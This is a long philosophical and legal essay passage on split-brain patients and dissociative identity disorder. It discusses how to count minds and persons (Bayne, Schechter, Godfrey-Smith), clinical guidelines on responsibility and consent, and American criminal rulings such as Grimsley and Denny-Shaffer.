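Parfit's argument against the Ego Theory needs two streams of consciousness at the same time. In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, Bayne (2008) argues that there may never be more than one at a time. In his example, a patient sees "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient says "ring", and the left hand picks out a picture of a key, but nothing the patient does shows any awareness of "key-ring". Bayne suggests that consciousness switches between the hemispheres as the patient's attention shifts, so that the patient is aware of "key" at one moment and "ring" at another, even though this looks like two separate experiences at once.

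Bayne's main evidence is the composite-face experiment, in which patients saw half of one face joined to half of another. If each hemisphere consciously saw its own half, the hemisphere whose face was not chosen should sometimes have objected. But patients almost always gave a single answer, and neither their words nor their expressions suggested that the other hemisphere disagreed. Jerre Levy, who ran the experiment, first took it to show two simultaneous perceptions but later proposed the switching account that Bayne defends. Bayne also cites a study by Teng and Sperry in which six patients could report items shown on either side alone but missed many when items appeared on both sides.

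One difficulty is that patients rarely report any sudden change in what they experience. Bayne compares them with people who ignore the left side of space after brain damage. In a study in Milan, such patients imagined standing in the cathedral square and named only the buildings on their right. When they imagined facing the other way, they named only the buildings they had left out before, and the inconsistency did not bother them. So people can fail to notice large changes in what they are aware of, although Bayne admits he has no full explanation for the split-brain case.

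The search experiment by Luck and colleagues is harder for Bayne's switching account to explain, because it suggests that the hemispheres were searching simultaneously. Bayne would have to say that one of the searches was unconscious at any given moment. The free-choice experiment that de Haan and colleagues propose would be a better test, because if the switching account is right, the two hemispheres should not be able to make separate conscious choices at the same time.

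Bayne thinks that the hemispheres of a split-brain patient take turns supplying the contents of consciousness, while structures deep in the brain, which the surgeon leaves intact, keep it continuous. This may sound like switching between identities in DID, and his reasoning suggests a single subject there too, because people with DID have those deep structures and an intact corpus callosum as well.

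### Schechter's two minds and one person

Elizabeth Schechter starts from three claims that cannot all be true: a split-brain patient has two minds, a split-brain patient is one person, and every person has exactly one mind. Most philosophers reject one of the first two. Schechter accepts both and argues that split-brain patients are an exception to the third. She also explained her argument in a series of posts on The Brains Blog.

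Schechter's case for two minds depends on how mental states affect each other. Within one mind, seeing a key normally leads directly to the belief that there is a key. Mental states can also affect each other indirectly, through action and perception. If you believe that your hairbrush is under the bed, you look there and see it. Separate people can influence each other only indirectly. After a callosotomy, Schechter argues, the hemispheres also depend mostly on the indirect route. For example, when the patient's left hand points to a picture of a key, he can say "key" only after he sees what the hand is pointing to.

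Schechter concludes that a split-brain patient contains two thinkers, which she calls R and L. Each is the whole human being minus the opposite hemisphere. Each therefore resembles someone who has lost a hemisphere to surgery, and such people clearly think. She also counts two agents, because R and L each form intentions and act on them.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs asked Schechter on The Brains Blog whether the distinction between direct and indirect interaction is sound, since even within one person, fear may involve sensing changes in the body. Schechter answered that indirect effects are common within a single mind, but that the test is whether mental states can also interact directly in their typical ways, as when seeing something produces a judgement about it. She added that two minds can interact directly to some extent without becoming one. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined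 twins with connected brains, and one may be able to see what the other is looking at, but Schechter has no doubt that they are two thinkers.

The argument that the two thinkers are one person starts from how patients talk. One thinker, L, does nearly all the talking and uses "I" for anything the body does. L may say "I didn't mean to do that", but according to Schechter's post on The Brains Blog, never "She did it". Schechter explains this by the shared body. You can tell yourself apart from other people because you feel and directly move only one body. L and the other thinker, R, feel and move the same one, so they can tell the patient apart from everyone else but not themselves from each other, except perhaps by learning the theory.

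Schechter thinks a person must be able to see herself as someone others can think about and judge. R cannot feel embarrassed in front of L, just as you cannot feel embarrassed in front of your left hand. Since R and L cannot treat each other as separate persons, she concludes that they are parts of one person.

People often tell Schechter that they would notice a second thinker in their body. She replies that each thinker would notice only that its body sometimes did things it had not intended. People struggling with addiction have that experience too, and they wonder what is wrong with them rather than whether someone else is there. Split-brain patients can also attribute anything odd to their years of seizures and their brain operation. This reply is reasonable, but it means that patients would say "I" whether there were two thinkers or only one. Their use of "I" therefore supports her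 step from two thinkers to one person, but not the claim that there are two thinkers.

At least one patient may be an exception to the pattern. William van Wagenen, the surgeon who performed the first of these operations, mentioned a woman who briefly referred to herself in the third person afterwards. But Schechter thinks he probably did not cut the whole corpus callosum in those early patients, and one brief lapse is weak evidence that the woman thought somebody else was there.

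Godfrey-Smith, in a review also titled *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*, is partly convinced, and thinks there are probably two minds at least some of the time. He is impressed by experiments in which the left hand wrote with a finger on the back of the right hand, apparently to tell the left hemisphere what the right had seen. One experimenter had to say, "Don't write!" The writing seems too well aimed to be compulsive, as the movements of an alien hand might be, since the left hemisphere can feel writing on the right hand more easily than it could detect writing on the table.

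These messages also create a problem for Schechter that Godfrey-Smith does not raise. If R writes a message to L, R seems to realise that L lacks some information, which comes close to recognising another thinker. Schechter could reply that people also write notes to themselves, but a note such as a shopping list is for later use, while R's message would be for someone who doesn't know the answer now.

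Godfrey-Smith himself objects that she spends too little time on two alternatives. The first is that patients have one mind in daily life and two in some experiments. He finds this less far-fetched than Nagel did, because a mind may be a pattern of activity, and patterns can form quickly. Something would still have to join the separated hemispheres in daily life, and Downey argues that patients use their bodies and surroundings to pass information between them. The second is partial unity, in which two experiences are each joined to a third but not to each other. For example, a patient might have one mood that colours two otherwise separate views of the world.

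Schechter answers in the book's appendix that a mood can spread from one side to the other and exist as a separate copy in each. Bayne doubts that partial unity makes sense. But if partial unity occurs, Nagel was close to the truth, because there would be more than one stream of consciousness but not quite two.

### Identities as persons, selves or parts

Identities in DID can have their own names, memories and aims, which is the obvious reason to count each as a person. *Dissociative Identity Disorder, Ambivalence, and Responsibility* (2016) calls this the Multiple Persons Thesis and rejects it. On that paper's account there is one person whose deepest needs and desires conflict. She forms identities so that she does not have to give up any of them, and then has the delusion that some of her own acts and wishes are not hers. This would explain why Eve White was so well behaved and Eve Black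 broke the rules, although most people with conflicting desires never develop identities. (In criminal law, Elyn Saks takes the idea of several persons seriously, while Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Stephen Behnke hold the one human being responsible unless she was insane.)

Kennett and Matthews (2002), in *Identity, control and responsibility*, also count one disordered person, but for a different reason. In *The unity and disunity of agency*, they discuss the view that acting effectively requires unity of purpose. At any one time, you have to settle conflicts among your motives. You also need unity over time, because many actions make sense only as parts of longer projects. Enrolling on a nursing course is pointless if you won't attend it. An identity that may lose control of the body tomorrow cannot rely on finishing what it starts, as a person normally can. On this view, the human being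 as a whole should be able to plan, and the disorder prevents her from doing so properly.

This argument fits split-brain patients easily. Bayne notes that they can drive and hold down jobs, so they seem able to plan as one person. The argument fits DID less well when one identity is in charge nearly all the time. A host who runs a household for years may plan better than many people without a disorder, and her plans may not include the other identities. The argument then needs a separate reason why the plans ought to be those of the whole human being.

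Jennifer Radden's book *Divided Minds and Successive Selves* takes a middle position by speaking of selves, which acknowledges the differences between identities without giving each of them a person's rights. According to a review in Metapsychology, she thinks that normal minds are less unified than we suppose, but that DID is still the clearest case of different selves in one body. The word "successive" fits the way that identities take turns, but it fits the intrusions that Spiegel describes less well. In a split-brain patient, the hemispheres operate together and seem to share one character and past, so there is little reason to speak of successive selves.

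The simplest position, animalism, is that a person is a living human animal. On this view, a patient with either condition is one person, however many streams of consciousness, memories or plans the animal has. An advantage is that we know how to count bodies. But animalism implies that in Parfit's transplant case you would stay behind with the body that had lost its brain, or die with it, even though the two people who woke up remembered your life. Schechter says that, in her experience, it is hard for anyone to be a consistent animalist in practice. A doctor also could not use animalism to determine whether a patient has a second subject who might be in pain, since an animal could in principle contain more than one.

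The table compares these positions. Several of their defenders wrote about only one of the two conditions, so the entry for the other is an inference from their reasoning.

| Position | Fact that decides the count | Split-brain patient | Person with DID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whole number of minds | Unity of the mind | No definite number | Perhaps no definite number |
| Bundle Theory | Links such as memory | One in ordinary speech, with two streams | One in ordinary speech, with weak links |
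| Switching stream | Stream of experience | One | One |
| Self-distinction (Schechter) | Whether thinkers can tell themselves apart | One, with two thinkers | Unclear |
| Multiple Persons Thesis | Separate memories, aims and self-reference | Probably one | Several |
| Unity of agency | Capacity for control and planning | One | One, disordered |
| Successive selves | Distinct selves | One self | Several selves in one body |
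| Animalism | The living body | One | One |

### When an identity says "she did it"

Schechter's argument has no obvious implication for DID, because the identities do what she says L never does. They refer to each other as "she", and they can blame, resent or hide things from each other. Eve Black let Eve White take her punishment, which makes sense only if she regarded Eve White as somebody else. Schechter writes that if L and R began to call each other "she", we would get a strong impression of two beings speaking through one mouth.

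An impression of two persons is not enough for Schechter's argument. She must first show that there are two thinkers before asking whether they can tell themselves apart. If they can't, they form one person. But if there is only one thinker, that thinker's mistaken belief that she is two people does not create a second thinker. Schechter's criterion can therefore make the number of persons smaller than the number of thinkers, but not larger.

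By Schechter's own test, identities are probably not separate thinkers in most of the patients whom psychologists have studied. In Huntjens's experiments, emotional associations passed from one identity to another even though nobody had told the second identity about them or let her watch the first, so the influence was direct. The Hogan twins show that a little direct interaction is compatible with two thinkers, but the twins have two largely separate brains, whereas nobody has found a boundary in the brain between one identity and another. The partial failures of memory give some support to counting identities as separate thinkers, but a single thinker also forgets things.

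Identities also don't tell themselves apart in the ordinary way. They share one body, as R and L do, so they can't use the body to do it. A patient may have learned from a therapist or a film that several people live inside her. Roelofs wondered what would happen if a split-brain patient read Schechter's book and began looking for a "body-mate" in the movements of the other hand. It would be very strange if reading the book turned one person into two. Schechter has a reason to say that it wouldn't, because she insists that the capacity to tell oneself apart must be immediate and not depend on theory. The same would apply to a patient who learned to say "she" in therapy.

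Other patients may say "she" because a thought or movement feels alien before they have any theory about it. That is closer to what Schechter requires, but a thought can feel alien and still be one's own. This seems to happen when people with schizophrenia believe that someone has put thoughts into their heads.

Her argument would imply that there are several persons if the identities were separate thinkers who could recognise each other without relying on a theory. The most useful evidence would be of one identity continuing to think and make its own judgements while another controls the body. Eve Black claimed to be aware of Eve White's experiences, which suggests something like this. But she could report this only when she was in control herself, so she might have been remembering Eve White's experiences and adding her own opinion of them afterwards.

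## Clinical rules on consent and responsibility

Doctors and therapists who treat DID get their main guidance from the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation (ISSTD), a professional society. Its *Guidelines for Treating Dissociative Identity Disorder in Adults, Third Revision* (2011) describe the patient as a single person who experiences having separate identities. Under these guidelines, clinicians "generally must" hold the whole person responsible for what any identity does, even if the patient doesn't remember it or felt unable to control it.

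Here ISSTD cites Jennifer Radden, a philosopher who has written on successive selves. ISSTD also accepts that in most patients each identity seems to have its own first-person perspective, so its rule doesn't depend on each patient being a single subject.

The society adopted its first guidelines in 1994 and has revised them three times. In July 2026, ISSTD's *Resources for Professionals* still offered the 2011 edition, so it appears to be current. It predates DSM-5 and the newer treatments based on "modes". But therapists who use those treatments also avoid treating identities as different people, so the whole-person rule has support from clinicians who disagree about much else. The evidence for the rule is mostly clinical experience. ISSTD says its recommendations are not a standard of care and that rigorous research on treatment is "still in its infancy".

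### Why therapists hold the whole person responsible

The most urgent reason is safety. ISSTD cites studies in which 67% of patients with dissociative disorders reported repeated suicide attempts and 42% reported self-harm. Some identities insist that they live in a different body, or that suicide would kill only the others. The host's promise not to take an overdose offers little protection if one of these identities later takes over.

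ISSTD therefore recommends safety agreements that cover every identity. The therapist speaks to all of them through whichever identity is present, rather than negotiating with each one, and checks that they all accept the agreement. Since any wording has loopholes, she should insist that the patient keep to the spirit of the agreement. Such agreements are mainly a temporary measure while the patient learns to control her own actions. If the therapist thinks the patient is unsafe, she should insist on more restrictive care, such as a hospital stay, whatever the patient has promised.

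Incentives are another reason not to excuse an act as another identity's. Suppose a patient runs up a debt and says that another identity did it. If her family pays the debt and never mentions it again, she has a reason, perhaps without realising it, to leave unpleasant acts to that identity, which could deepen the division between the identities. ISSTD warns therapists not to suggest that identities are more independent than they already are, and excusing an act as somebody else's would do that.

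Therapists also have to avoid favouring one identity over another, such as a polite host over an identity who shouts. ISSTD considers it harmful to treat any identity as more real or important than the others, or to tell the patient to get rid of one. An identity whom the therapist excludes may also sabotage the treatment. ISSTD allows temporary exceptions when someone's safety requires them. The long-term goal is integration, in which the identities cooperate more closely and, in some patients, eventually become one.

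### Responsibility and blame

It seems unfair to hold a woman responsible for something she can't remember and couldn't prevent. Brennan's master's thesis in health ethics, *Determining Medical Decision-Making Capacity for Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2020), cites two philosophers who would probably agree. Walter Glannon ties moral responsibility to the ability to form beliefs about the foreseeable consequences of an action. Stephen Braude argues that people with DID who cannot foresee those consequences are not morally responsible. If they are right, ISSTD holds some patients responsible for acts they don't deserve blame for.

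Clinicians reply that responsibility in treatment is different from moral blame. ISSTD tells therapists to see unsafe behaviour as a way of coping with great pain rather than as "bad", and says the patient needs to replace it with something better. Her responsibility is to help prevent the behaviour from happening again. Similarly, nobody blames a driver for his first epileptic seizure, but he has to stop driving afterwards.

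This is a good reply as far as the future is concerned, provided that the patient can influence what her other identities do. At the start of therapy she may not know that they exist. And a host who wakes up on a locked ward after another identity's overdose has lost her freedom over something she doesn't remember, which may feel like punishment whatever the staff call it. (Criminal courts do assign blame, so they need a different justification.)

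Critics can also object that the whole-person rule silences identities. ISSTD tries to prevent this by asking therapists to help patients consider every identity's wishes and needs when making decisions, and it says that telling identities to "go back inside" is countertherapeutic. But it also advises clinicians to avoid a patient's own words for her identities if those words would strengthen her belief that they are separate people. If a patient sincerely holds that belief, her therapist will listen to each identity but won't accept what some of them say about themselves. This is a real drawback, but a therapist can hardly endorse the belief when a patient thinks that one identity could kill another and survive.

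### How switching strains the tests of capacity

A patient's consent is valid only if she has the capacity to make the decision. Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2019) explain in *Taking capacity seriously?* that most capacity laws of the late twentieth century adopted a "functional" test, based on whether someone can make a specific decision at a specific time and not merely on whether she has a mental disorder. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. American courts use similar tests, though they more often refer to appreciating one's situation than to retaining information.

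Understanding becomes difficult when only one identity has heard the explanation. Brennan imagines a woman with breast cancer whose two identities, Jane and Lucy, are unaware of each other. Her doctor explains the treatments only to Jane, so Lucy knows nothing about them. The doctor can usually solve this by explaining them again to Lucy. The problem is harder to solve if Lucy denies that the body is hers, because a patient has to understand that the treatment will happen to her.

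Jane may also have forgotten the explanation by the next time she is in control. Under the English test, someone who can retain information only briefly may still be able to decide. But surgeons often operate days or weeks after a patient agrees, so a written summary that every identity can read would be useful.

To weigh the options, a patient needs some idea of what matters to her, and her identities may disagree about that. Brennan retells the case of a 23-year-old with two identities, Sarah and Jamie. After a sexual assault, Sarah disappeared for six years, during which Jamie began hormone therapy. When Sarah returned, she was distressed to find her body changed. Brennan concludes that the patient, as Jamie, could not judge how the treatment would fit into her life as a whole.

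That conclusion seems too strong. Nobody can consult the person they will be in six years, and many patients later regret treatments they were capable of choosing. If Jamie was in control throughout those years, Jamie's preference may have been more stable than most people's. A doctor who knew about Sarah should have asked what she might want, and might have begun with the treatment's more reversible steps. But waiting for Sarah's consent could have meant refusing treatment indefinitely because of an identity who might never return.

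The communication test is a problem if the patient's answer changes with every switch. Slater, in *Can Dr. Jekyll Sign for Mr. Hyde?*, a law student's article on California law, notes that a patient can fail this test, even if each answer is clear, when illness makes her change her mind so often that nobody can carry out the treatment.

The functional test applies at a specific time, so two identities could pass it on different days and make opposite decisions. Brennan tries to avoid this by looking at the patient's identities together and requiring more agreement as the risk increases. Any identity could accept a bandage for a minor burn. For a leg amputation, the identities should share the relevant values, or the patient should know what each of them wants and be able to decide which values matter most. If the identities are unaware of each other, staff could put the decision to each one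 separately. If the identities disagree completely and cannot resolve the disagreement, Brennan thinks the patient may lack capacity.

Refusing treatment can be riskier than accepting it. A patient with a severely infected leg could die while staff wait for another identity to appear. Clinicians don't take the decision away from an ordinary patient just because she both wants and dreads an amputation. Disagreement between identities is a good reason to assess a patient's capacity more carefully, but it is weak evidence that she lacks capacity.

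### Whose answer counts

Slater points out that lawyers have written much more about DID and crime than about civil matters such as consent to treatment. Clinicians therefore have little legal guidance on what to do when two identities both seem capable of deciding but disagree. He discusses a hard case from the legal scholar Elyn Saks, in which a woman with DID needs an immediate blood transfusion to survive. The identity in control is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses. The other identities are desperate to accept, but the Witness won't let them take over.

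Slater considers four people or groups whose answer the doctor could follow:

- The host has the most obvious claim, but often retreats under stress and may be unable to answer.
- The identity in control can answer, but may be one who wants to punish the others by refusing treatment.
- A dissenting minority could have a veto, because part of the patient has not consented. But most people have some reservations about a serious operation.
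- A majority of the identities could decide. Slater finds this the least problematic choice, and suggests that if the patient has come to the hospital, most of them probably want treatment.

The last inference is weak, since an ambulance may have brought her. It is also unclear who would vote. Brennan quotes Carol Broad, a woman with DID who knew of six identities when she was diagnosed in 2008 and later counted twenty-six. A majority would have been four votes at first and fourteen later, although the same woman would be having the operation. A vote also treats the identities as separate voters, which the whole-person rule is meant to avoid.

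Brennan gives more weight to the main identity, if the patient recognises one and that identity has capacity. He reasons that the patient will live with the result for longest in that state. This is a sensible point about consequences, but it is hard to reconcile with ISSTD's warning against treating one identity as more important. A clinician could consider how long each identity is usually in control without giving the main identity a permanent right to overrule the others.

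A guardian could give a clear answer, but would face the same disagreement among the identities. Saks suggests the guardian could talk to as many of them as possible and try to get them to agree. Slater doubts this would help in the transfusion case, where there is no compromise between accepting blood and refusing it.

### An operation agreed on Monday and refused on Thursday

Suppose a surgeon offers to remove a woman's gallbladder after several painful attacks. On Monday she listens to the risks, asks sensible questions and signs the form. On Thursday, the day of the operation, she gives a different name, says nobody has told her about any operation and refuses it.

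A surgeon who follows the whole-person rule treats both the signature and the refusal as the patient's own. The patient can withdraw her consent before the operation, even if she doesn't remember giving it. If she has capacity when she refuses on Thursday, the surgeon must not operate. It would be wrong to tell her that the real patient has already agreed.

But Monday's conversation still matters. The surgeon should postpone the operation, tell her what she agreed to and why, and ask what she objects to now. She may be afraid of the anaesthetic, or a stranger's touch may bring back memories of abuse. ISSTD advises the therapist to warn medical staff about such difficulties and, before surgery, to work with any identities who deny that the body is theirs. In important discussions, the therapist may also insist that "all parts who need to know should listen". The surgeon can then ask the patient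 again whether she wants the operation, on more than one day if possible.

If she settles on an answer, the surgeon should follow it. If her answers keep alternating, the surgeon shouldn't wait for the identity who said yes and then rush her into surgery, because that would amount to the surgeon choosing which identity decides.

Her reason for refusing also affects how her capacity is assessed. A patient who would rather live with the attacks than risk surgery may be making a poor decision, but she has the right to make it. If she says that the operation cannot affect her because it is someone else's gallbladder, she has not understood what she is refusing. The surgeon may then conclude that she lacks capacity at that moment, and use Monday's consent as evidence of what she wants. But if the operation can be delayed, it is better to wait until she can decide than to operate while she resists.

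Now suppose that her gallbladder is badly infected and she could die within a day. There may be time for one careful conversation and a call to her therapist, but not for a series of appointments. If she lacks capacity and doctors cannot restore it in time, they can treat her in her best interests, and her consent on Monday is a reason to operate. If she has capacity and still refuses, they can't overrule her just because the case is urgent. Saks's transfusion case is hard because the identity in control may fully understand that she will die. The doctor would have to show that she could not weigh the decision, and disagreement from other identities is not enough to show this.

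Reversibility also matters. The surgeon can accept Thursday's refusal fairly easily because the patient can change her mind next week, whereas removing her gallbladder is permanent. The agreement of whichever identity is present is usually enough for a short course of tablets, since another identity can stop taking them. Sterilisation is rarely urgent and often permanent, so a doctor who knows that the identities disagree should wait for an answer that remains stable for months.

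### Agreements made in advance

The patient's identities could agree before Monday how to handle such a decision. They could choose who will talk to the surgeon, keep a shared notebook, and promise that none of them will cancel an operation without reading the notes and phoning the therapist. Such an agreement can settle practical matters and prevent a refusal caused only by missing information. It is also good evidence of what the patient wants if she later lacks capacity.

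The agreement cannot take away her right to refuse on Thursday. Any patient may tell her surgeon in January to ignore a refusal in March, but if she has capacity in March, the surgeon must respect that refusal. The agreement also doesn't show what an identity who took no part in it would want. ISSTD says that safety agreements are no substitute for the clinician's own judgement, and the same should hold for this agreement.

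Every identity has to keep a safety agreement, but any of them can withdraw consent to surgery. These rules are consistent because they protect the patient against different things. A safety agreement is meant to stop her from harming herself or others, and the therapist can insist on hospital care if it fails. Consent protects her body from what other people want to do to it, so one identity's promise shouldn't allow a surgeon to operate while another objects.

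### Consent before and after split-brain surgery

Before a callosotomy, the patient's hemispheres are still connected, so the surgeon can obtain consent in the usual way, or from a parent if the patient is a young child. A careful surgeon would explain that the hands may work against each other for a while and that the patient may no longer be able to put some information into words. If Schechter is right, the operation also leaves the patient with two thinkers. But nobody is better placed to accept that risk than the patient, whose decision affects both hemispheres' future just as anyone's decisions affect their own.

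After the operation, doctors explain a new treatment aloud, and the patient answers aloud and usually signs with the right hand. Doctors accept the answer and the signature as the patient's, although both usually come from the left hemisphere, and don't ask the right for separate consent. Few right hemispheres could give it, since P.S.'s right hemisphere was unusual in being able to spell out answers.

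This is less troubling than the disagreement over the gallbladder. Both hemispheres are present at the same appointments, and they seem to want much the same things, judging by P.S.'s second set of ratings. Still, the right hemisphere's silence is not good evidence that it agrees. TJ's left hand failed to follow most spoken commands, so her right hemisphere might have understood little of a conversation about the risks of surgery.

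If a patient agreed aloud to a drip but kept pulling it out with the left hand, a doctor could not tell at once whether the movement was an objection or involuntary. Under the whole-person rule, the sensible response would be to stop, check whether the drip hurts, and explain it again using gestures and pictures that the right hemisphere can follow.

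## Court rulings on criminal responsibility

A criminal court, unlike a therapist, has to decide whether the defendant deserves punishment for a past act. If she says another identity did it, the court needs a view on whose state of mind counts.

### The insanity defence and involuntary action

The basic idea, according to the psychiatrist John Beahrs (1994), is that people deserve punishment only if they know what they are doing and can choose otherwise. A crime in English and American law therefore normally requires both a bad act and a bad state of mind, as Behnke (1997) explains in *Assessing the Criminal Responsibility of Individuals with Multiple Personality Disorder*.

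Under the M'Naghten rule for the insanity defence, set out in an English case of 1843, a defendant is insane if mental illness kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Many American courts now ask whether he lacked "substantial capacity" to appreciate that it was wrong, and some also excuse people who could not control their behaviour.

A defendant who claims involuntary action says that his body moved but he did not act, for example because he was sleepwalking or having a seizure. Behnke notes that this defence has no formal standard, and that courts and legislatures have instead listed the kinds of behaviour that qualify.

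Courts usually send defendants acquitted as insane to a psychiatric hospital, whereas those who acted involuntarily may go free. The defendant may have to prove either defense. In American federal courts, defendants must prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence. Court News Ohio reports that in 2018 a divided Ohio Supreme Court let a trial judge require a man to prove his claim that disease or injury had made him unconscious when he severely beat someone.

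Defendants with DID have tried both defences, and neither fits well. If one identity carefully planned a crime of which the host knew nothing, it is unclear whether the defendant knew what she was doing. (Whether she is fit to stand trial is a separate question.)

### From Milligan to Grimsley

In 1978 an Ohio court found Billy Milligan not guilty of rape by reason of insanity. According to Farrell (2011), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder: Medicolegal Challenges*, the reasoning was that he lacked an integrated personality and so was not culpable. The verdict caused public outrage. It came from a trial court, so it did not bind other courts.

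Juanita Maxwell, the hotel maid whose alternate identity Wanda Weston admitted to a killing, was also acquitted and went to a psychiatric hospital. Kabene and colleagues report that police arrested her again in 1988 for two bank robberies. She again blamed Wanda and said she had not received proper treatment. She pleaded no contest, and the court released her for time served.

Other courts were less receptive. In *Darnall* (1980), an Oregon murder case, the appeals court held that having multiple personalities does not automatically rule out responsibility, so the trial judge was right to leave the question to the jury.

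Robin Grimsley was charged with drunk driving. A test found 0.21% alcohol in her blood. She said that news of a lump in her breast had brought out Jennifer, an impulsive and angry identity with a drinking problem. She argued that she had acted neither consciously nor voluntarily, because Robin did not know what Jennifer was doing and could not control her.

In *State v. Grimsley* (1982), the Ohio Court of Appeals rejected this argument. The judges said that there was one driver and one defendant, and that it did not matter which state of consciousness she was in as long as the personality in control was conscious and acting by choice.

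In this passage, the Ohio Court of Appeals was answering a claim of involuntary action, though later writers often treat the passage as a rule about insanity. The court also held that drunk driving was a strict liability offence, so the prosecution did not have to prove a guilty state of mind. It reversed Grimsley's conviction because the trial court had wrongly refused her a jury, although some summaries suggest that the conviction was upheld.

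The Georgia Court of Appeals extended the reasoning to insanity pleas a year later in *Kirkland*, a bank robbery case. The defence relied on a psychogenic fugue, a dissociative state that the person may not remember afterwards. In Farrell's summary, the court held that a defendant's other personalities, fugues or moods are not subject to legal inquiry. The inclusion of moods suggests the judges were worried that many people who commit crimes could truthfully say they would not have done so in a different mood.

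Ohio courts have continued to convict defendants with DID. Marlene Dumas had at least seven identities, and every psychiatric report included a diagnosis of DID. The trial judge acquitted her on three counts but convicted her of felonious assault and driving under the influence. The Ohio Court of Appeals affirmed the judgment in *State v. Dumas* (2012).

Of the seven American rulings that Farrell lists from 1978 to 2000, only *Milligan* accepted the defence. This probably exaggerates how often it fails. Prosecutors generally cannot appeal against an acquittal, so successful defences rarely produce the written opinions that lawyers collect. Farrell's list also leaves out Maxwell's acquittal and the most important ruling in favour of a defendant, *Denny-Shaffer*. (Most of the well-known cases are American, although New Zealand's Court of Appeal dealt with one, *R v Hamblyn*, in 1997.)

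### The nurse who took a baby

Bridget Denny-Shaffer was a labour and delivery nurse in New Mexico. In May 1991 she entered a hospital in Las Cruces wearing a lab jacket, said she was a medical student named Linda, and left with a newborn boy hidden under her arm. She drove to a former boyfriend's home in Texas, told him the baby was his, and asked him to bury a placenta in the front yard. She then took the baby to her family in Minnesota. When police stopped her car 13 days after the abduction, she told her daughter to hide the baby under a pillow.

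According to the Tenth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Denny-Shaffer* (1993), Mary Alice Conroy for the government and Teresita McCarty for the defence both diagnosed the defendant with multiple personality disorder. Neither thought that the host, Gidget, had consciously taken part in the abduction. They believed that an adolescent identity called Rina had been in control, perhaps together with another called Bridget.

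Conroy thought that each identity knew what she was doing, or was very capable of knowing it, and could make moral judgements. McCarty could not say whether the identities in control had known that taking a baby was wrong.

Conroy also told the court that Denny-Shaffer's responsibility depended on how the court read the law. If the law required every identity, or at least the host, to have understood the act, she was not responsible. If the court saw her as a single individual with several components, it should ask whether the personality in control had understood the act, and by that test she was responsible. The remaining disagreement was mostly about the law, so another psychiatric examination would not have settled it.

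The trial judge considered only the identities in control. Since nobody had shown that they failed to understand what they were doing, he refused to let the jury consider insanity. Denny-Shaffer's lawyer had no other defence and gave up the jury trial. The judge then convicted Denny-Shaffer and sentenced her to 63 months in prison.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeal court, reversed the conviction. The federal statute excuses a "defendant" who, because of a severe mental disease or defect, could not appreciate the nature or wrongfulness of the act. Neither its wording nor legislative history shows how to apply it to someone with several identities. The judges applied the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused. They also thought it unreasonable to ignore evidence that the host had not known of the abduction.

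The judges ruled only that a jury could find Denny-Shaffer insane. They accepted that the host's ignorance could be enough for an acquittal, though they did not tell juries to ignore what the other identities knew.

The federal insanity defence covers people who could not understand what they were doing, but no longer those who could not control it. A host personality who watched the abduction helplessly would have known that it was wrong, and so might have no defence, yet she would hardly deserve more blame than a host who noticed nothing.

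The length of the crime also makes responsibility harder to judge. Conroy's report contained some evidence that Gidget was present during parts of the journey after the abduction, so she might have knowingly kept the baby even if she was innocent of taking him.

### One theft under three tests

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke (2001), in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, find three tests in the American rulings. *Grimsley* looks at the identity in control, and *Denny-Shaffer* looks at the host. In *Rodrigues* (1984), a court in Hawaii said that it had to examine every identity separately. (In *Wheaton*, in 1993, another court discussed the control test and the host test under the names "specific alter" and "global alter".)

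The tests can lead to different verdicts on the same facts. In *United States v. Denny-Shaffer and Multiple Personality Disorder*, Hindley (1994) imagines a man whose host identity, Abe, is gentle and well liked. Another identity, Bob, is aggressive and dislikes Abe. Abe does not know that Bob exists, but he has blackouts and comes round in strange situations.

Suppose Bob goes into a jeweller's shop, waits until the assistant turns away, puts a watch in his pocket and leaves. He knows this is theft and could have left the watch alone. That evening Abe finds the watch and has no idea where it came from.

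| Test | Whose mind matters | What the court finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity in control | Bob's | He knew that he was stealing | Guilty |
| Host | Abe's | Because of his disorder, he knew nothing of the theft | Not guilty by reason of insanity |
| Every identity, if one guilty identity is enough to convict | Both | Bob is responsible and Abe is not | Guilty |
| Every identity, if one innocent identity is enough to acquit | Both | Bob is responsible and Abe is not | Not guilty by reason of insanity |

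As Behnke notes, the *Rodrigues* court never explained what should happen if some identities are guilty and others innocent. The test that examines every identity is therefore incomplete and needs two rows.

The choice of test also determines which missing evidence hurts the defendant. If Bob never appears in front of a psychiatrist, nobody can tell what he understood. The defence then fails for lack of proof under the control test, as it did at Denny-Shaffer's trial, but evidence about Abe may be enough under the host test.

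Another problem with the host test is that the host can change. If Bob took over Abe's job and his dealings with his landlord and bank, Bob might become the host. The same theft would then lead to a conviction, although Bob knew no more about right and wrong than before. It is hard to see why a conviction should depend on which identity usually handles daily affairs.

The control test avoids this problem but can also produce odd results. If an identity who believed he was four took the watch, he might not understand that it was wrong. The man would then have a defence, even though Abe knew that stealing is wrong and might have been in control ten minutes earlier.

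### Courts that excluded the evidence

Some courts avoid choosing a test by not letting the jury hear about DID. In *Lockhart* (2000), a sexual assault case, a West Virginia court excluded evidence of the disorder. Farrell attributes this to a lack of scientific support. In *Greene*, a defendant in Washington State blamed one of his 24 identities for an attack on his therapist. The court excluded the DID evidence, including expert testimony, as unreliable.

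One reason to doubt such evidence is that a diagnosis of dissociative identity disorder depends heavily on what the defendant reports, and a defendant has a motive to lie. Kenneth Bianchi, for example, pretended to have another identity after his arrest for murder. Marsh and colleagues' study with actors showed that a diagnostic interview is poor protection against such pretence.

The second reason is that, even if the man in the jeweller's shop does have DID, the jury still does not know what he understood when he took the watch. A psychiatrist usually meets the identities weeks or months later and must rely largely on their accounts of who was in control. If the court has not chosen between the three tests, the psychiatrist also cannot know whose understanding is relevant.

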